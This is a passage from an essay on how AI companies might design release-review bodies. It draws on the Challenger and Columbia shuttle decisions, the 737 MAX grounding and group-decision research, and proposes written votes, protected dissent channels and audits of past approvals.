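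Automatic rules should also be used mainly to stop or delay things, not to approve them. Software can stop a job, and a rule can forbid release until certain tests are complete, but passing those tests shouldn't trigger release automatically. Tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so reviewers need a chance to notice important facts that the rules don't account for.

Companies will sometimes need to change a rule, as Anthropic did, but they shouldn't do so while the rule is stopping one of their own models. A company could publish each change 90 days before it takes effect and keep applying the old version to any model already on hold. If waiting would be dangerous, for example because a rule was preventing an urgent repair, the full review body could grant an exception for that one model and give its reasons in writing.

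## Why do review bodies approve what they should have stopped?

A review body can follow its procedure, give signed reasons and still approve something that kills people. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, NASA and its contractors produced several inches of paper certifying that the shuttle was ready. None of it covered a known problem with the rubber seals in the booster rockets. One seal failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

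### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol engineers heard on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would move into place too slowly to seal the joints. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

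At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they raised this by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, heard advice to delay the launch and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" and chose not to alert Aldrich.

A second call, with 34 participants, began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, presented the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Forecasters expected the air to be about 26°F at launch time. When someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't. He had only the test results and flight damage he had already presented.

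Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the day before a launch. He said a 53-degree limit might mean waiting until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk in private.

The private discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and with photographs of soot that had leaked past a seal on the coldest earlier flight. Boisjoly recalled that none of the engineers spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling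 the engineers.

At about 11 p.m. a Thiokol vice president, Joe Kilminster, came back on the line, said the evidence was inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's managers hadn't heard the private discussion, so they took the silence for agreement. Hardy asked for a written recommendation, and Kilminster signed one and faxed it.

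Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that were supposed to recover the boosters from a rough sea, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the seals were a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. The launch director, the head of the launch site, NASA's head of spaceflight and Aldrich all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known.

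### The flights missing from the comparison

Thiokol and NASA already had most of the numbers that Boisjoly lacked. But that night they compared only the flights on which heat had damaged the O-rings. Those flights took place at between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage |
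|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the probability that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3%.

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But it would have been a good answer to a manager who wanted numbers, and an engineer could have worked it out in a few minutes.

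Earlier reviews had also dropped the temperature problem. After the coldest flight, in January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis saying that cold made leaks more likely. By NASA's top-level review in February, the analysis had been reduced to a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. That summer, because of seal damage, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal flag that the problem needed attention before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

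### Did Challenger's managers knowingly break the rules?

According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission argued that managers at both organisations knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, yet neither warned senior shuttle officials nor moved quickly to reduce the risk. Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

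The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that view in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find misconduct, but concluded from NASA's records that the managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures. The rules formally allowed waivers, for example. Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers investigated, found a reason to think the damage tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged later damage against this broader idea of what was normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, and it did not require anyone to decide to do something reckless.

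Her account fits the final night well, because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy broke no rule by going ahead. It fits the waivers less well, because NASA required its centres to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Marshall didn't. Confusion may explain that failure as much as concealment does, since staff had mistakenly marked the seal problem as closed five days before the launch.

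Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for anyone designing a review body. A company can replace dishonest managers, but even conscientious people can get used to a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### Columbia's foam

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The design rules allowed none of the insulating foam on the external fuel tank to come off during launch, but some did on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, with each safe landing, staff came to see debris damage as a repair job between flights rather than a danger to the crew.

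The closest call came in 1988, when debris from a booster left 707 marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a heat-shield tile. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander believed that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. NASA changed the booster material and had closed the case by the time of the next flight's review.

In October 2002 a foot-long block of foam broke off a space shuttle's fuel tank, near where the tank joined the orbiter, and damaged a booster. Photo analysts recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show it was harmless before flying again. Managers ordered a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding another such foam loss at 99%. The Columbia accident board later found that foam had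 broken off that spot on about 10% of flights. At that rate, the chance of it happening at least once in two flights is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

The second of those flights was Columbia's. On 16 January 2003, foam hit the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day but couldn't see the damage, so they asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to seek pictures from the military. Formal procedures for this had existed for years, according to NASA (2011), but staff had rarely used them. The accident board counted two more requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to find the damage.

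Meanwhile, engineers estimated the damage with a computer program called Crater. Its makers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-shield tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the program usually overestimated damage, and they never fully explained the uncertainty to the managers.

The Mission Management Team, which was in charge during the flight, should have met every day but met only five times in 16 days. At its meeting on 21 January the chair, Linda Ham, said of the foam strike that "there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in whether NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses were good, because bad reasons could delay the next mission. In an email that day she called them "lousy".

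Ham ended the attempts to get pictures on 22 January, after asking other managers whether anyone had a firm requirement for them and finding that nobody did. She didn't ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. One of their leaders, Rodney Rocha, had pressed his own managers for outside pictures. When he learned the answer was no, he wrote an angry email but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

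The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer to photograph the shuttle. Furniss reported that Gehman said nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board later described a risky rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home. Managers had assumed that nothing could be done, so nobody tried to work out such a plan while there was still time.

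### Three days in March 2019

Aviation regulators faced a similar decision when an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Investigators hadn't yet established what caused the second crash, so each regulator had to decide how much evidence it needed before grounding the aircraft.

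| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Evidence it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff |
| European Union | 12 March | A possible common cause, as a precaution |
| Canada | 13 March | Satellite data suggesting that the two flights had followed similar paths |
| United States | 13 March | Refined satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site |

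Some engineers at the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had wanted to act sooner. Shepardson reported that they recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because they saw similarities between the crashes. One reason to wait was that other data suggested the crashes didn't involve the same system, according to Wallace in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*. One engineer drafted an analysis that estimated the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. Airlinerwatch (2023) quotes the government's inspector general as saying that the analysis remained unfinished and never went to managers for review, because the FAA lacked detailed flight data.

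No 737 MAX crashed during those three days, but waiting was still a poor decision. An early grounding that proved mistaken would have inconvenienced airlines for a few days, while waiting risked the lives of everyone on another airliner. The FAA had made a more harmful decision after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

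### Proving danger or proving safety

In all three cases, the people who were worried had to prove the danger. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. On the last night it had to prove that it wasn't, and he noticed the switch only several days later.

Boisjoly and his colleagues could never have met that demand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Columbia's engineers faced a similar problem. They needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but managers wanted them to show first that the pictures were necessary.

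Safety cannot be proved with certainty, which was the problem with Anthropic's original pause rule. A more workable rule states the conditions that the evidence covers and requires a hold outside them. Thiokol's 53-degree limit was such a rule. An AI company that had tested only single copies of a model on day-long tasks could approve that use, but it would have to delay a plan to run hundreds of cooperating copies for a week until it had tested that too.

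Mulloy's objection to such limits was fair, because the shuttle had flown 24 times without one and Thiokol proposed one the night before a launch. Every new model is also outside past experience in some respect. A company should therefore write down the conditions that matter well before a launch, so that nobody can dismiss them as last-minute inventions.

Schedule pressure does most harm when the evidence is inconclusive, because people then tend to go ahead with whatever they had already planned. It is harder to establish how much it influenced the shuttle decisions. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but he had an obvious reason to say so. The Columbia board concluded, more cautiously, that NASA's target date of 19 February 2004 for launching an important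 part of the space station "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions.

### What members keep to themselves

A group can fail to use what its members know even when nobody hides anything. Psychologists study this with an experiment called a hidden profile. The experimenters give some facts to every member and each of the other facts to only one. They choose the facts so that the best option looks bad to each member alone but becomes clear if the group pools what it knows.

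In a classic 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every student saw all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths and only some of a rival's weaknesses, though the four together had all the facts. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate. Their members mostly discussed what everyone already knew, which supported the rival.

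In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large difference for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

These experiments exaggerate the problem because their shared facts are deliberately misleading. But they may also understate it, since the students had no boss in the room and no launch to delay. In the earlier invented case of the three software flaws, everyone on the panel would know that customers expected the model on Thursday. Perhaps only the security engineer would know that one test copy still had network access, and only the hospital manager would know that repairs take six weeks. If the panel discussed only what everyone already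 knew, it would talk mostly about the Thursday deadline.

Hidden profiles explain only part of the Challenger decision. Thiokol's engineers told their managers what they knew, forcefully and more than once. But when the managers rejoined the call, they presented a single company position and didn't mention that the engineers still opposed the launch.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

Asking members to write down their judgement before they talk takes perhaps 15 minutes and preserves disagreements that discussion might suppress. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether such disagreement helps by asking 135 groups of three to choose among job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start did much better, even when every member initially preferred a wrong candidate.

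Panel members shouldn't begin by announcing their votes. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences first paid less attention to the facts that came later and made worse decisions. A panel could instead have each member write down a provisional vote and the facts behind it, read out only the facts, discuss them, and then reveal the votes. The evidence comes from laboratory groups, but the method takes so little effort that it is worth trying before there is better evidence.

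Recording each person's position would have helped on the morning of Challenger's last launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle, was worried about ice on the launch pad and told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe flight. NASA's managers didn't take this as a recommendation against launching. Ice didn't cause the accident, but the exchange shows how people can miss a warning when it is worded too carefully. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes a complaint from the commission's hearings about "a lot of 'maybes'" and a call for people to take stands and for NASA to keep a record. A chair could ask every member by name for a yes or a no, and count anything else as a no. The vote would take a few minutes, and writing out the reasons might take another hour. A company has time to do that before a release, and in an emergency it can write them out after the stop.

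Whether written reasons improve a decision depends on who will read them. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they must explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what the reader wants, they tend to supply it, and if they have already decided, they tend to defend the decision. Reasons addressed only to a chief executive who is eager to launch could therefore make the decision worse. Sending them to the board as well would help, and would begin to make up for the missing records of dissent in 2026. After the 737 MAX crashes, the inspector general also recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions, NBC San Diego reported.

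Dissenters also need a direct route to whoever makes the final decision. For Challenger, this would have taken one call, and Marshall's managers were already speaking to Aldrich by phone that night. Rocha's unsent email shows that such a route is of little use to people who are afraid to use it. A panel's secretary should therefore ask known doubters to speak instead of waiting for them to come forward. The final decision-maker could limit the delay by allowing each dissenter ten minutes and one reply.

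People who use such a route need protection afterwards. After Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission he had argued against the launch, his company moved him to a lesser job. It restored him after members of Congress protested. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier AI companies from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. But the company only has to update the person who reported once a month, and its officers and directors once a quarter. A tester who reports a danger a few days before a release would need a much faster process.

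A technical authority is a group of engineers with their own budget who can withhold approval whatever the project's schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA and didn't, so it recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers. Under the new arrangements, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety refused to approve a shuttle launch in July 2006 because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle flew safely.

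That flight is weak evidence about who was right, because even a launch with a 10% chance of disaster usually succeeds. But the objection did reach the top, in writing, before the launch. The two officials didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. An AI company could fund its evaluators through the board instead of the product team. The evaluators would add little delay when they agreed with the product team, and perhaps several days when they didn't. The company would have to pay them all year, including for work the product team might consider duplication.

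Reviewing a past approval does not delay the original decision. Organisations usually investigate failures and ask whether delays were necessary, but they rarely re-examine an approval that seems to have turned out well. Yet the shuttle flights without O-ring damage revealed the danger of cold. When the Columbia board had NASA review old launch film, staff found two foam losses from the critical spot that nobody had noticed at the time, bringing the total to seven.

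An outside reviewer could take a random sample of the requests a company's review panel approved each year and judge each one from the original file before learning what happened afterwards. Reviewing eight of 40 approvals at two days each would take 16 days. The sample should also include holds, but a reviewer who examined only holds could find needless ones and not dangers the panel had missed. The panel would soon learn that approving requests was the safer way to avoid criticism.
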